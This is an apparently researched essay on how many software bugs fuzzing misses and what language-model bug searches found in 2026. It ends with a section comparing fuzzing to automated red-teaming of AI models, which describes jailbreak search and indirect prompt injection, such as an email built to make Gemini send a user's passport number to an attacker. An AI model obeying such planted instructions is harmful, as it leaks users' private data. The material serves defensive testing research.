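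The list of curl vulnerabilities had reached number 90 in June 2019, about two years after the project joined OSS-Fuzz. It had reached 148 by October 2023, and curl's table of affected versions now goes up to 239, so developers have published 149 vulnerabilities since June 2019. If OSS-Fuzz has still found only six, all of them after that date, it found 4% of the 149.

An unusual year lowers that percentage. curl published number 172 on 7 January 2026, so about 67 of the 149 have appeared since then. Without those, OSS-Fuzz found 6 of 82, or 7%. OSS-Fuzz may also have found more than six by now, since Stenberg was writing in 2022. But it would have needed to find almost 70 more, after its reports had become rare, to reach even half of the 149.

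Görz and colleagues found that curl's fuzzing was ineffective for around a year, starting at the end of 2022, because the encryption library OpenSSL no longer compiled as part of the fuzzing build. Some harnesses still worked, so the build as a whole did not fail, and the developers did not fix the problem until early 2024. A lack of finds in 2023 is therefore not evidence of how many bugs curl contained.

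An exact count would require checking each named finder. Even that would undercount the bugs found by fuzzing, because the records list who found a bug but not how. A bug that a researcher found with her own fuzzer is recorded the same way as one found by reading the code.

Like Chrome's CVEs, the list leaves out bugs that developers fixed before a release, so the small share doesn't mean that OSS-Fuzz did little for curl. The list does show which vulnerabilities OSS-Fuzz missed, and they fall into two quite different groups.

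Most of the curl vulnerabilities announced in the year to August 2022 were old. *Increased CVE activity in curl?* (2022) reported that they had been in curl's releases for an average of 3,245 days, or almost nine years. The average vulnerability therefore first appeared in a release about four years before curl started using OSS-Fuzz, and went undetected through more than four years of fuzzing. A few very old bugs could have raised this average, but the average for all of curl's vulnerabilities was also high, at 2,867 days.

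Many of these bugs involve no memory errors, so sanitizers would miss them. The four medium-severity vulnerabilities numbered between 165 and 172 are all of this kind. In three of them, curl failed to check a server's certificate properly under certain conditions, and in the fourth it ignored some of the user's encryption settings. Another bug, which curl credits to Muhamad Arga Reksapati, had been in the code since version 7.12.0, released in 2004. When a program switched from one proxy server to another, curl could send the second proxy the login data meant for the first, which a fuzzer would treat as a successful transfer.

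The other group is much smaller but more worrying. Only three of the 149 vulnerabilities are rated high severity, and developers introduced all three after June 2019, when OSS-Fuzz was already testing every new version of curl. At least two were memory errors, the kind AddressSanitizer detects. All three reached users, and one was in curl's releases from 7.69.0 to 8.3.0, a span of more than three years.

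curl is not unusual in having vulnerabilities left after years of fuzzing. A single researcher found 29 new ones in the media framework GStreamer in December 2024, seven years after it joined OSS-Fuzz, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*.

Keller and colleagues compared OSS-Fuzz's finds with the vulnerabilities that projects announce. Of 18,794 OSS-Fuzz bugs from projects that also had CVEs, only 9.2% were of the same type as a CVE in the same project, and the researchers concluded that fuzzers are far from comprehensive. That conclusion is plausible, but the 9.2% doesn't support it very well, because it is a share of OSS-Fuzz's bugs, most of which are crashes and hangs that nobody would announce as vulnerabilities. Measuring what fuzzers miss would require the share of CVEs that are of a type fuzzers can detect.

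### What a fair comparison would need

The studies of OSS-Fuzz's records follow only projects that joined it, so they can't show how those projects would have done without it. Keller and colleagues came closest to a comparison, using Li and Paxson's 2017 study of security bugs in open-source software as a benchmark. The median lifespan was 438 days for the bugs in that study and 303.5 days for OSS-Fuzz's bugs, both calculated as the median of each project's median. They concluded that OSS-Fuzz had helped to shorten bug lifespans.

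The difference may have little to do with fuzzing. The two studies covered different projects and years, and most of OSS-Fuzz's bugs were not security bugs. More importantly, the 303.5-day figure covers only bugs that OSS-Fuzz found, so the proxy bug in curl, which lasted more than twenty years, would not have affected it. A tool that found only easy bugs would seem to shorten bug lifespans even if developers would have found the same bugs just as soon without it.

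Projects joined OSS-Fuzz at different times, so researchers could run a better test. They could take 100 projects that joined in 2018 and 100 similar ones that joined in 2022, and compare the vulnerabilities that developers introduced between those years. They would have to count only those that outsiders reported, because OSS-Fuzz's reports exist only for projects that had joined. If outsiders eventually reported 60 in the late group and 40 in the early one, fuzzing would appear to have prevented about a third of these reports.

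Making the groups similar would be difficult. Google accepts projects that are widely used or critical to the internet, and outsiders search those projects harder for bugs, which would make fuzzing look less effective than it is. Maintainers who join early may also be more careful about security, which would make it look more effective. The groups would also need similar amounts of new code and similar habits in requesting CVEs, and the late group would need to include only projects that had not run their own fuzzers.

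The researchers would also have to wait, because some vulnerabilities take years to find, as most of curl's did. But OSS-Fuzz starts work on the late group in 2022 and may remove bugs there before outsiders can report them, which would make the groups look more alike than they were. Stopping the count in 2022 would avoid this but miss the vulnerabilities found later.

Finally, OSS-Fuzz tests some projects much more thoroughly than others. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code. Görz and colleagues collected daily coverage figures for hundreds of projects, so researchers could compare bugs reported from outside OSS-Fuzz in code that the fuzzers had executed with those in code that they had not. Making this comparison within each project would control for many of the differences between maintainers, although code that is easy to fuzz may also be where people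 find bugs most easily.

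## Which vulnerabilities survive years of fuzzing, and how many were left?

Fuzzing finds a bug only if a harness passes input to the faulty code, some input triggers the fault, and the fault causes a crash or a sanitizer report. If any of these conditions isn't met, a bug can survive for years, no matter how many machines run the fuzzers. In 2026, language models that search source code without running it began finding large numbers of bugs in Chrome and Firefox. These discoveries give a first, rough idea of how many bugs fuzzing had missed.

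### Code without a harness

Ubuntu's default document viewer opens PDF files with a library called Poppler, which had 16 fuzzers on OSS-Fuzz and coverage of about 60%. The viewer also opens DjVu files, an older format for scanned documents, with a library called DjVuLibre. The OSS-Fuzz build didn't include DjVuLibre, so Poppler's coverage figure didn't count that code. A researcher at GitHub found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre, and a colleague wrote an attack that compromises a computer as soon as the victim opens a malicious file.

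The same researcher found a different kind of gap in Exiv2, a library that reads and writes photo metadata. People who fuzz media formats usually focus on the code that reads files, because attackers supply those files, and neglect the code that writes them. But a website that makes thumbnails of uploaded photos may run both kinds of code.

Attackers have also used bugs that fuzzers missed for lack of a suitable harness. In Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, the security researcher Ben Hawkes recalls a flaw in the font library FreeType that became known only through an attack, despite years of heavy fuzzing. He thinks fuzzing would have found it if someone had updated the harnesses to match how programs use FreeType.

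In mid-April 2026, FuzzingBrain, a research team at Texas A&M University, began using language models to write new harnesses for Chromium and the libraries it depends on, to see what bugs they would find. A model divided each library into groups of related functions and wrote down the rules for calling them before writing the harness. The team also checked that the fuzzer's bytes reached the intended function. In about two weeks, it produced 472 harnesses for 58 libraries and reported 30 bugs. Maintainers confirmed or fixed 16, rejected 3 and had not yet decided on the other 11.

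Some of these libraries, including the image library libwebp, had been on OSS-Fuzz for years. One of the new harnesses triggered a memory error in the video library libaom within 60 seconds. Ordinary fuzzing could therefore have found such bugs much earlier with the right harness. But the team needed about 30 harnesses for each confirmed bug, and some of its reports were about programs running out of memory or stopping at a failed check. So the result doesn't suggest that the libraries were full of serious vulnerabilities.

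### Harnesses that test less than they seem to

In 2021 Tavis Ormandy, of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, found a serious bug in NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library. To verify a digital signature, NSS copied it into a 2,048-byte block of memory without checking that it fitted. A longer signature overwrote the memory after the block, including pointers to functions that NSS was about to call, so an attacker could take control of the program. The mistake resembles the one in the NOTE parser, except that NSS wrote past the end of a block instead of reading past it.

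The original code dated from 2003, and the bug had been exploitable since 2012. Ormandy (2021) had trouble explaining how it had lasted so long. Mozilla and OSS-Fuzz both fuzzed NSS, and Chrome's developers had fuzzed it separately until 2015. The fuzzers had relevant inputs and good coverage of the vulnerable code, and AddressSanitizer detects this kind of error easily. A few kilobytes of the letter A in place of a real signature were enough for the attack.

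Ormandy found the explanation in the harnesses. One harness tested the code that turns a certificate's raw bytes into objects in memory, then discarded the objects without using them to verify a signature. Other harnesses did run the verification code, but with fixed certificates, so the fuzzer could never lengthen the signature. OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of all the harnesses into one figure, which made the vulnerable code look thoroughly tested. Ormandy recommended reporting coverage separately for each fuzzer.

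He also blamed a 10,000-byte limit on the fuzzers' inputs. But by his own figures, a 2,076-byte signature is long enough to reach the function pointers, and a certificate with a key and a signature of that length would fit within the limit. Raising the limit would probably not have helped without a harness that passed the fuzzer's certificate to the verification code.

Ormandy found the bug while testing an experimental fuzzer that recorded which chain of function calls led to each piece of code, as well as whether the code ran. He doubted that the new method was the reason he found it, because he thought even rudimentary fuzzing could have found the bug earlier.

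Other harnesses are broken. FuzzingBrain audited 586 harnesses from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects. A language model checked them against a list of 16 requirements, and short fuzzing runs tested whether the suspected faults were real. The team found 53 faults, about one for every eleven harnesses. Maintainers confirmed or accepted 45 of the proposed repairs and rejected one.

One fault was in a harness for libyaml, a library that reads and writes a common format for settings files. A helper function returned 1 on success, but the harness treated 1 as a failure and stopped after the first item, so about half of the harness had never run. Changing a single character fixed this and raised the number of code branches the fuzzer covered in a short run from 166 to 2,479.

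A harness for OpenSSL called functions in the wrong order, so the encryption code it was meant to test never ran. Once the harness was fixed, the fuzzer found an over-read within seconds in OpenSSL's implementation of DES, an old encryption method. The bug had been there for more than 25 years, but FuzzingBrain lists it as low severity.

The 53 repairs revealed only one other hidden bug, a memory leak. Two bugs is a small yield, although longer fuzzing with the repaired harnesses may find more. The audit covered only the projects' existing harnesses, so it couldn't identify code that had no harness.

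### Conditions that mutation rarely meets

Even a good harness can miss a bug if the fuzzer never generates an input that triggers it. In September 2023, Apple's security team reported a memory error in libwebp to Google. Google fixed it in Chrome within days and warned that attackers already had an exploit.

The error was in the code for Huffman coding, a compression method that gives frequent values short codes and rare values long ones. To decode an image, libwebp builds five lookup tables in a single block of memory. Its developers calculated how large the tables could be in a valid image and made the block exactly that size. An attacker could supply four valid tables of the largest possible size, followed by a fifth that was invalid in a particular way. The library wrote the fifth table's entries before checking whether the table was valid, and some landed outside the block.

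If a single bit is wrong at any stage, libwebp rejects the image and no memory error occurs. Coverage feedback does little to help a fuzzer find such a bug. In the NOTE example, every correct letter added coverage, but building a slightly larger Huffman table runs mostly the same code as building a smaller one, so the fuzzer gets little sign that it is closer to the error.

OSS-Fuzz had tested this part of libwebp extensively without finding the bug, as SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* also points out. After fixing the bug, Google released a fuzzer specifically for the Huffman code. Hawkes ran it on the vulnerable version for a while, but it didn't find the bug either. He suspects that someone discovered the bug by reading the code.

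A simpler example from GitHub is a web server that divides by a number calculated from a field in the user's request. The fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without a crash. The divisor is zero only when the field is 4,312. Every other value runs the same lines, so coverage doesn't guide the fuzzer towards that one.

Fuzzers can miss bugs that need large inputs or long running times, because they limit both to stay fast. A bug in the library libxml2 requires an input of more than two gigabytes, but the fuzzer AFL limits inputs to about one megabyte. An attack on a counter in Poppler took 12 hours, but fuzzers usually end each run in well under a second. Other bugs depend on conditions outside the input. Galloway (2024) described an integer overflow in dav1d, a video decoder that browsers use, which occurs only when the decoder runs several threads at once.

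Adding machines is an inefficient way to find the remaining bugs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that each further bug within a fixed time requires exponentially more machine time.

### Faults that cause no crash

In early 2026, Chrome's security team found a bug that had been in the browser for more than 13 years. Chrome handles web pages in sandboxed processes called renderers, which can't open files on the user's computer themselves. They have to request such actions from the main browser process, which has more rights. The bug allowed an attacker who controlled a renderer to make the browser process read local files. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* attributes the bug to insufficient checking of data in the navigation code.

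Even if a fuzzer had sent the browser process exactly the right request, AddressSanitizer would have reported nothing, because every memory access would have been valid. The process would have opened the file, read it into a buffer of the right size and continued normally.

Engineers could have added a check that crashes the program whenever a renderer is about to receive a file it isn't allowed to access. The fuzzer could then have reported the crash. But somebody has to think of each rule before a fuzzer can test it, and a browser has many rules about which parts may trust each other. Developers haven't written all of these rules down, and Google now encourages them to do so in files that its language models can read.

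### What language models found in 2026

Google's team found the 13-year-old bug with a search system built on Gemini, Google's language model. The team had used language models since 2023, at first to improve its fuzzers. The 2026 system gives the model information about all of Chrome's earlier CVEs and the full history of changes to Chrome's code. A second AI agent critiques the proposed bugs, using the developers' notes on trust between components. The team runs the search repeatedly because one run may find a bug that another missed.

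The system reads the code without running it, so it doesn't need a harness, an input that triggers the fault, or a crash. It can therefore find bugs that survive fuzzing for any of the reasons above.

The effect appeared in Chrome's release notes that spring. According to SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI*, the notes from late March and early April credited Google with finding only a handful of vulnerabilities. The number rose to 16 on 15 April, 21 on 28 April and 100 on 5 May. The 5 May update, Chrome 148, fixed 127 vulnerabilities (Heise's *Google Chrome*), so Google had found almost 80% of them.

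The credit "Reported by Google" doesn't show which method found a bug. Google still said in its June release notes that sanitizers and the fuzzers libFuzzer and AFL detect many of Chrome's security bugs. SecurityWeek at first inferred the role of AI from the timing, and Google confirmed it in July. Google may have listed its own finds less fully before May, in which case part of the rise from a handful to 100 came from more complete release notes.

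Chrome 149 and 150 together included 1,072 security fixes, an average of 536 per version, compared with an average of fewer than 47 in the previous 23 versions.

Mozilla reported a similar jump in Firefox, which it had also fuzzed for years. It found more than 270 vulnerabilities with the help of Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. By comparison, Atefi and colleagues counted 294 valid security reports on Firefox from all finders in all of 2021, including duplicates.

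The table shows how many bugs some of Chrome's 2026 updates fixed. The figures come from Heise for Chrome 148 and 149; SecurityWeek's *Chrome 148 Update Patches Critical Vulnerabilities*; OpenNET's *Обновление Chrome 149.0.7827.102 с устранением 17 критических уязвимстей* for the second Chrome 149 update; Google for Chrome 156; Arntz's *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help* (2026); and PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* for the December update.

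| Update | Security fixes | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 148, 5 May | 127 | 3 |
| Chrome 148, later update | 79 | 14 |
| Chrome 149, June | 429 | 22 |
| Chrome 149, a week later | 74 | 17 |
| Chrome 156, 20 October | 353 | 6 |
| Chrome 158, November | 204 | 6 |
| Chrome 158, 1 December | 229 | 21 |

These are release dates, and some of the bugs had been known for months. For example, the notes for Chrome 152, which Google released on 25 August, include a critical bug that an outsider reported on 27 March and several that Google found in late May.

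### Outsiders kept finding critical bugs

By autumn, Google had been searching Chrome with language models for more than half a year, but outsiders still found most of the critical bugs in some updates. Xinyang Ge, a security researcher at Anthropic, reported four of the six fixed in Chrome 156, one came from OpenAI's Codex Security, and Google found the other. All five outside reports arrived between 5 and 15 October, and Google released the fixes on 20 October.

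Ge also reported ten of the 21 critical bugs that Google fixed on 1 December. It is uncertain how many of these Anthropic's Claude found. Google's notes for Chrome 156 credit Claude with assisting on only one of Ge's four critical bugs, and PCQuest points out that Google has not explicitly credited Claude with all ten of the December bugs either.

PCQuest also reports that Anthropic's earlier AI-assisted research found 62 vulnerabilities that Google had fixed by Chrome 156. That number can't be compared with the 353 fixes in Chrome 156, because Google may have fixed some of the 62 in earlier versions.

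Chrome changes every day, so some of the bugs outsiders reported may have been only weeks old, and their reports don't prove that Google's search had missed old bugs. Google also runs its models on every new change, so its tools must have missed these bugs either in the old code or when they were introduced, unless Google had found them too and credited the outsider who reported first.

### Old bugs, minor bugs or new ones?

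The jump from fewer than 47 fixes per version to 536 could mean that Chrome contained many old bugs that fuzzing had missed, that Google had begun to count more minor bugs as security bugs, or that developers were adding bugs faster than before.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Google says it made its severity guidelines clearer and easier to apply automatically, which may have changed how it rated many bugs. Language models also now propose fixes for most vulnerabilities, so developers can fix minor bugs they might once have postponed. Some of the 1,072 fixes could therefore be for bugs Google already knew about.

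Whether a crash counts as a vulnerability also depends on a project's written policy. FuzzingBrain found a use-after-free error in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that occurs when the engine loads a malicious snapshot of its own saved state. The error was real, but the maintainers rejected the report because, under V8's policy, they assume that attackers can't supply such snapshots.

But minor bugs can't account for the whole jump. According to SecurityWeek's *Chrome 149 Patches 429 Vulnerabilities*, more than 100 of the 429 bugs fixed in the first release of Chrome 149 were critical or high severity. That is more than twice the earlier average for bugs of every severity.

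Critical bugs increased even more. Google fixed 39 of them in the first two updates of June, which OpenNET says is more than in the previous ten years. The 309 critical reports in the tracker data don't necessarily contradict this, because they include duplicates and bugs that never reached Stable. Google's new guidelines may have moved some bugs into the critical category. But Heise reports that Google paid $97,000 for the most serious bug in Chrome 149, and it is unlikely to have paid that much for a minor bug with an inflated rating.

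New code is even less likely to explain most of the jump. Within a few months, developers would have had to start adding security bugs more than eleven times as fast. AI coding tools may have increased the amount of new code, but Google has published nothing to suggest a change of that size.

If bugs had continued to appear at the earlier rate, two versions would have contained fewer than 94 fixes. The other 980 or so must be a mixture of old bugs, minor bugs that Google would not previously have fixed or counted, and any increase in new ones. Old bugs are probably the largest part, judging by the size and speed of the jump. Google's automated system records when each bug first entered the code, so Google could settle the question fairly easily, but it has not published those dates.

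The old bugs also lower the earlier shares of bugs caught before release, though without the dates nobody can say by how much.

### Could fuzzing have found them?

Sanitizers could not detect some of the old bugs, such as the 13-year-old sandbox escape. Insufficient checking of untrusted input was one of the two most common types of critical and high-severity bugs in Chrome 149, and many bugs of that type do not violate memory safety.

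The other common type was use-after-free, which AddressSanitizer detects well. The 17 critical bugs fixed a week later included use-after-free errors in the code for Bluetooth, gamepads, printing, autofill and the tab bar. Fuzzers probably missed these bugs because none had performed the right actions in the right order. For instance, a bug might occur only if the user closes a tab while a print window is still open. With a suitable harness and enough time, a fuzzer could find such a bug without a language model.

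The models found bugs that the fuzzers Google was running could not reach, but other fuzzers might have reached some of them. What a fuzzer can reach depends partly on how much work engineers have put into its harnesses. Language models have reduced that work. FuzzingBrain estimates that writing its 472 harnesses by hand would have taken one person about a year and a half.

Google says fuzzing is still especially good at finding bugs caused by interactions between distant parts of the code. This is plausible because a model has to detect that the two parts conflict, while a fuzzer only has to run both and record the crash. Google has not published how many bugs each method finds that the other misses, so we can't check how large this advantage is.

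### How many are left?

The number of fixes had not fallen by October, as it should have if Google and outsiders had found most of the old bugs by the summer. Chrome 149 and 150, which were four-week versions, had 1,072 fixes between them, or about 134 a week. Chrome 156, after the change to two-week versions, had 353, or about 177 a week. Chrome 158 had only 204, but Google fixed another 229 bugs in its update of 1 December. Arntz (2026) also gives that total in *21 critical vulnerabilities in the latest Chrome update*.

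The steady numbers don't prove that many old bugs remain. More people were searching in autumn than in spring, probably with better models, so they could have found as many bugs even if fewer were left. New code also keeps adding bugs, so even a browser with no old bugs would need some fixes every week.

Comparing two independent searches would give a better estimate. Suppose Google has found 1,000 bugs, and an outside team using other tools finds 100, of which 20 were already on Google's list. If both searched at random, Google had found about 20% of all the bugs, so the total is about

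1,000 × 100 / 20 = 5,000.

Together the two teams have found 1,080 different bugs, which leaves 3,920 undiscovered. If 80 of the outside team's bugs had been on Google's list, the estimated total would be only 1,250, with 230 undiscovered.

The real total would probably be higher than such an estimate. Bugs that are easy for one team to find are usually easy for the other, especially if both use language models, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance. A bug that no current model can recognise would be on neither list and would not affect the estimate.

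This calculation requires the number of Anthropic's reports that were about bugs Google had already found. Neither company has published it, and Chrome's release notes usually name one finder for each bug, even if several people reported it. Google presumably knows the number, which would be much more informative than another total of fixes.

SecurityWeek reported in May that Claude Mythos had found only one vulnerability in curl, and that experts disagreed about what this meant. Taken alone, the result suggests that a well-maintained program can have few bugs left for even a strong model to find. But curl is far smaller than a browser, so we would expect it to have fewer bugs in total.

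However, curl's developers have published about 67 vulnerabilities in 2026, so the program had many more bugs than the one Mythos found. If they published most of these before Mythos searched the code, other people had already removed the bugs it might have found. If they published most of them afterwards, Mythos missed bugs that others could find, and its single find would reflect the limits of one search more than the number of bugs left in curl.

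## How closely does automated red-teaming of AI models resemble fuzzing?

Automated red-teaming and fuzzing work in much the same way but produce very different results. Both generate inputs automatically, run them on a target, check the results and build on the inputs that worked best. A fuzzer usually finds a definite fault that a developer can reproduce and remove, whereas a red-teaming system finds a response that a grader has flagged. The grader may be wrong, the model may respond differently next time, and the same weakness may reappear with different wording after developers have retrained the model.

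### The red-teaming loop

Security teams red-team their own systems by attacking them to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Microsoft's AI red team grew out of this kind of work. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft soon had too many AI products, of too many kinds, to test entirely by hand. Automated red-teaming systems typically have three parts, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026): an attacking model, a target, and a judge that decides whether the attack worked.

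The usual starting point for automated red-teaming is *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). One language model wrote half a million questions to start a conversation, and a chatbot answered them. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive text, flagged 3.7% of the answers (18,444) as offensive.

The researchers then used these successes to guide the next round. In one version, they showed the attacking model some questions that had worked and asked for more. In another, they trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its questions drew offensive answers. The success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacking model kept generating questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Penalising the attacking model for drifting from its original style preserved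 more variety, but fewer attacks succeeded.

*GPTFUZZER* (2023) explicitly borrowed from black-box fuzzing. Its seeds are known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and it alters copies of them to make test inputs.

### How Google tests Gemini

Google DeepMind runs automated attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes tests of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in emails or documents that an AI agent reads for its user.

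In one scenario, the user's passport number appears earlier in the conversation, and the user asks Gemini to summarise the latest email. That email contains text meant to make Gemini send the number to the attacker. The attack counts as a success only if Gemini calls its email function with the attacker's address and the correct number.

For each scenario, the team wrote 2,000 conversations with different private data and set some aside for the final test. The attacking software had to develop a text that worked across many conversations, since a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had said. The team used three main search methods. One had a model propose attacks and a second model criticise them. Another added random fragments of text and kept those that made the harmful call more likely. The third explored a tree of rewordings and dropped the least promising ones.

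Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with the correct responses and ran the searches again on the new model. The table shows the success rate of the best attack each method found.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of rewordings | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Proposals and criticism | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
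| Random fragments | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. The training data included attacks through the email function but not the calendar function, so some of the protection carried over to a tool the model had not trained on. These figures are for the model without the extra safeguards in Google's products.

OpenAI's newer system trains the attacker and the defenders together. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes rewarding the attacker for a successful attack and a defender for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As each side improves, it gives the other harder practice. OpenAI has used attackers of this kind in training every production model since GPT-5.2, though it still considers robustness "far from solved".

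### A crash or an opinion

AddressSanitizer checks whether a program has broken a precise rule about memory, whereas a grader that looks for harmful text has to interpret what the text means. Even a small error rate in the grader causes serious problems when failures are rare.

Suppose a developer makes a million attempts on a model that fails once in 100,000, which produces about ten real failures. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless responses, it also produces about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all ten real failures, only about 1% of the flagged responses are real failures. A person who spends five minutes on each flagged response would need about 84 hours to check them all, or more than eight hours per real failure.

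Fuzzing couldn't work at its usual scale with a detector that wrongly flagged one input in a thousand. The 14.4 trillion inputs that Moroz and Serebryany described would have produced 14.4 billion false reports alongside 112 real bugs.

Real graders can be much worse than the one in the example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several graders with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 responses. One grader wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless responses, and another missed 74% of the jailbreaks. In the example, the first would raise about 230,000 false alarms, and the second would catch two or three of the ten real failures. These rates are rough because they come from only 100 responses.

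A larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated grader had flagged as harmful. By its counts, people judged only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful, although its text gives 22% as the harmless share. The audit then tested four other graders on an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses from this set, and they were right only slightly more than half the time. Combining several graders didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes unanimously wrong.

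That result makes the graders look worse than they would in ordinary use, because the audit left out every response that the first grader had marked safe. Most of those were plain refusals, which any grader should recognise. But the flagged responses are the ones a developer has to act on. The errors can also change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. It made a very large number of attempts, and each one was another chance for a false alarm.

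Some automated red-teaming uses a detector almost as good as a sanitizer. Google's test checks for an exact function call, so it doesn't need to interpret a response. Like a sanitizer, it would miss a failure it doesn't check for, such as an agent leaking the passport number in another way. Automated testing of what agents do therefore resembles fuzzing more closely than testing of what chatbots write does.

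An exact check can still count attacks that no real attacker could carry out. Wallace and colleagues use language models and ordinary code to reject attacks that change parts of the test an outsider wouldn't control, and their attacker gets no reward for such attacks. V8's maintainers made a similar judgement about a single report when they rejected the malicious-snapshot bug, but a red-teaming system has to make these judgements automatically during training.

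### Finding unexplored ground

Code coverage guided the fuzzer towards the word NOTE, but it is almost useless for a language model, because nearly every prompt runs the same code on different numbers. Researchers have instead measured which of a model's neurons a prompt activates, but *RACC* (2026) describes this as impractical for large language models because it takes too much computation. It proposes tracking a much smaller number of safety-related patterns in the model's internal state. Even if this works, a set of prompts could produce all of those patterns without including every kind of attack.

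A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) called red-teaming "a very hard exploration problem" because a prompt can be any possible text.

Many systems measure variety by sorting attacks into categories. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a list of 132 kinds of prompt injection, grouped into 34 techniques and six classes. Its system tries every kind and counts a technique as covered once an attack using it succeeds. Damianakis and Psounis note that researchers still have no shared standard for distinguishing one technique from another.

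Unlike code coverage, this type of coverage can also depend on whether the target has flaws. A fuzzer can cover 90% of a program that has no bugs, but if only successful attacks count, a perfectly robust model gets a coverage of zero however thoroughly anyone tests it. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), which counts coverage by type of policy violation, acknowledges that a higher figure can mean either a better testing method or a less safe model.

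A high success rate can hide narrow testing. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which a search that kept repeating what worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that favoured new ideas had a success rate of 40.0% but found 81. They also cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general automated attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could also have used that technique, so it had clearly not explored the technique properly.

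Red-teaming systems can also lack a signal of partial progress. Google's attackers measured progress by the probability of a harmful function call, or by how closely the response resembled such a call. If the only signal is success or failure, an attacker that always fails has nothing to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes this problem for attackers trained by reinforcement learning against the strongest current models. The fuzzer in the NOTE example would have the same problem if the parser compared all four letters at once.

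Code coverage can also mislead, as it did for Mozilla's NSS library. But engineers could eventually look up which lines each harness had run, and no comparable record exists for a language model.

### How many bugs, and do they come back?

ClusterFuzz groups crashes by their stack traces, which a language model's failures don't produce. Perez and colleagues sorted the chatbot's failures into 100 groups of similar questions, but they chose the number of groups themselves, so it doesn't show how many separate weaknesses the chatbot had.

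*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) suggests treating AI weaknesses that developers can't fully fix as classes and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability. Security teams already distinguish types of software weakness (CWEs) from individual vulnerabilities (CVEs). A thousand successful rewordings of one trick could then be one class and a thousand vulnerabilities, so totals from different developers are comparable only if the developers count in the same way.

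Reproducing a failure is also harder, because a language model's output is usually partly random. If a prompt causes a harmful response 1% of the time, 100 repeats have only a 63% chance of producing it at least once. A developer who thinks the problem is fixed would need about 300 clean repeats to be 95% confident that the rate is now below 1%. Those repeats would probably miss a failure that still happened once in 1,000 attempts, which could matter in a product with millions of users.

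A minority of the bugs that fuzzing finds are flaky, meaning they don't reproduce reliably, and developers leave most of these unfixed. Red-teaming can't set aside intermittent failures as easily, so *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often each failure recurs in independent trials, as well as how many distinct failures its system finds.

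### A patch or more training

A developer can fix the NOTE parser by checking the length byte against the size of the file. For the HELLO file, this single check stops all 250 values that are too large. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier says that defenders can patch the code and deny the vulnerability to attackers "forever".

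Retraining a model gives no such guarantee. Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, which worked 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. Judged as a software regression test, which repeats the input that once caused a failure, this result would mean the training had fixed most of the problem. But when the team developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario.

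ClusterFuzz's regression test also shows only that one input no longer causes a crash. But the fuzzer keeps trying variations, and a programmer can read the patch to see which other inputs it blocks. Nobody can read a model's altered weights that way. Shi and colleagues used the same search methods in training and testing, and they call any protection against other methods "unquantifiable".

Training against one weakness can also make another worse. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which researchers added attacks that mostly followed two patterns to a model's training. The success rate of an unseen type of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis also report that Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in its tools' output, and found that early versions became more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted. Software patches introduce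 bugs too, but developers can usually trace them to a particular change.

Developers can also add protection around the model. In the calendar scenario, a warning not to reveal private information cut the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. But a user may want the agent to share that information, and Shi and colleagues think the warning may work less well against attacks with several steps.

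The closest equivalent to a software patch is a limit on what the agent can do. If ordinary code prevents an agent from emailing strangers, an attacker can't bypass that rule by manipulating the model. The agent becomes less useful, and the attacker may still find a harmful action that the rule allows, but developers can test the rule like any other software.

### Before and after release

AI developers can test a model during training, before release, and for as long as people use it. *CART* (2026) describes a shift from one-off audits towards repeated testing whose results can hold back a release. Chrome's release-blocking labels can also hold back a release, but they apply to individual bugs. For a model, the developer has to decide what rate of successful attacks is acceptable, because the rate is unlikely to reach zero.

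Outsiders can search new Chrome code immediately, but they usually can't attack an unreleased AI model unless its developer invites them, so the developer has time to test it with its own tools first. After release, a company that runs a model on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, without waiting for users to restart a browser, as Google must with Chrome. If the company has published the model's weights, though, it can't change the copies other people have downloaded.

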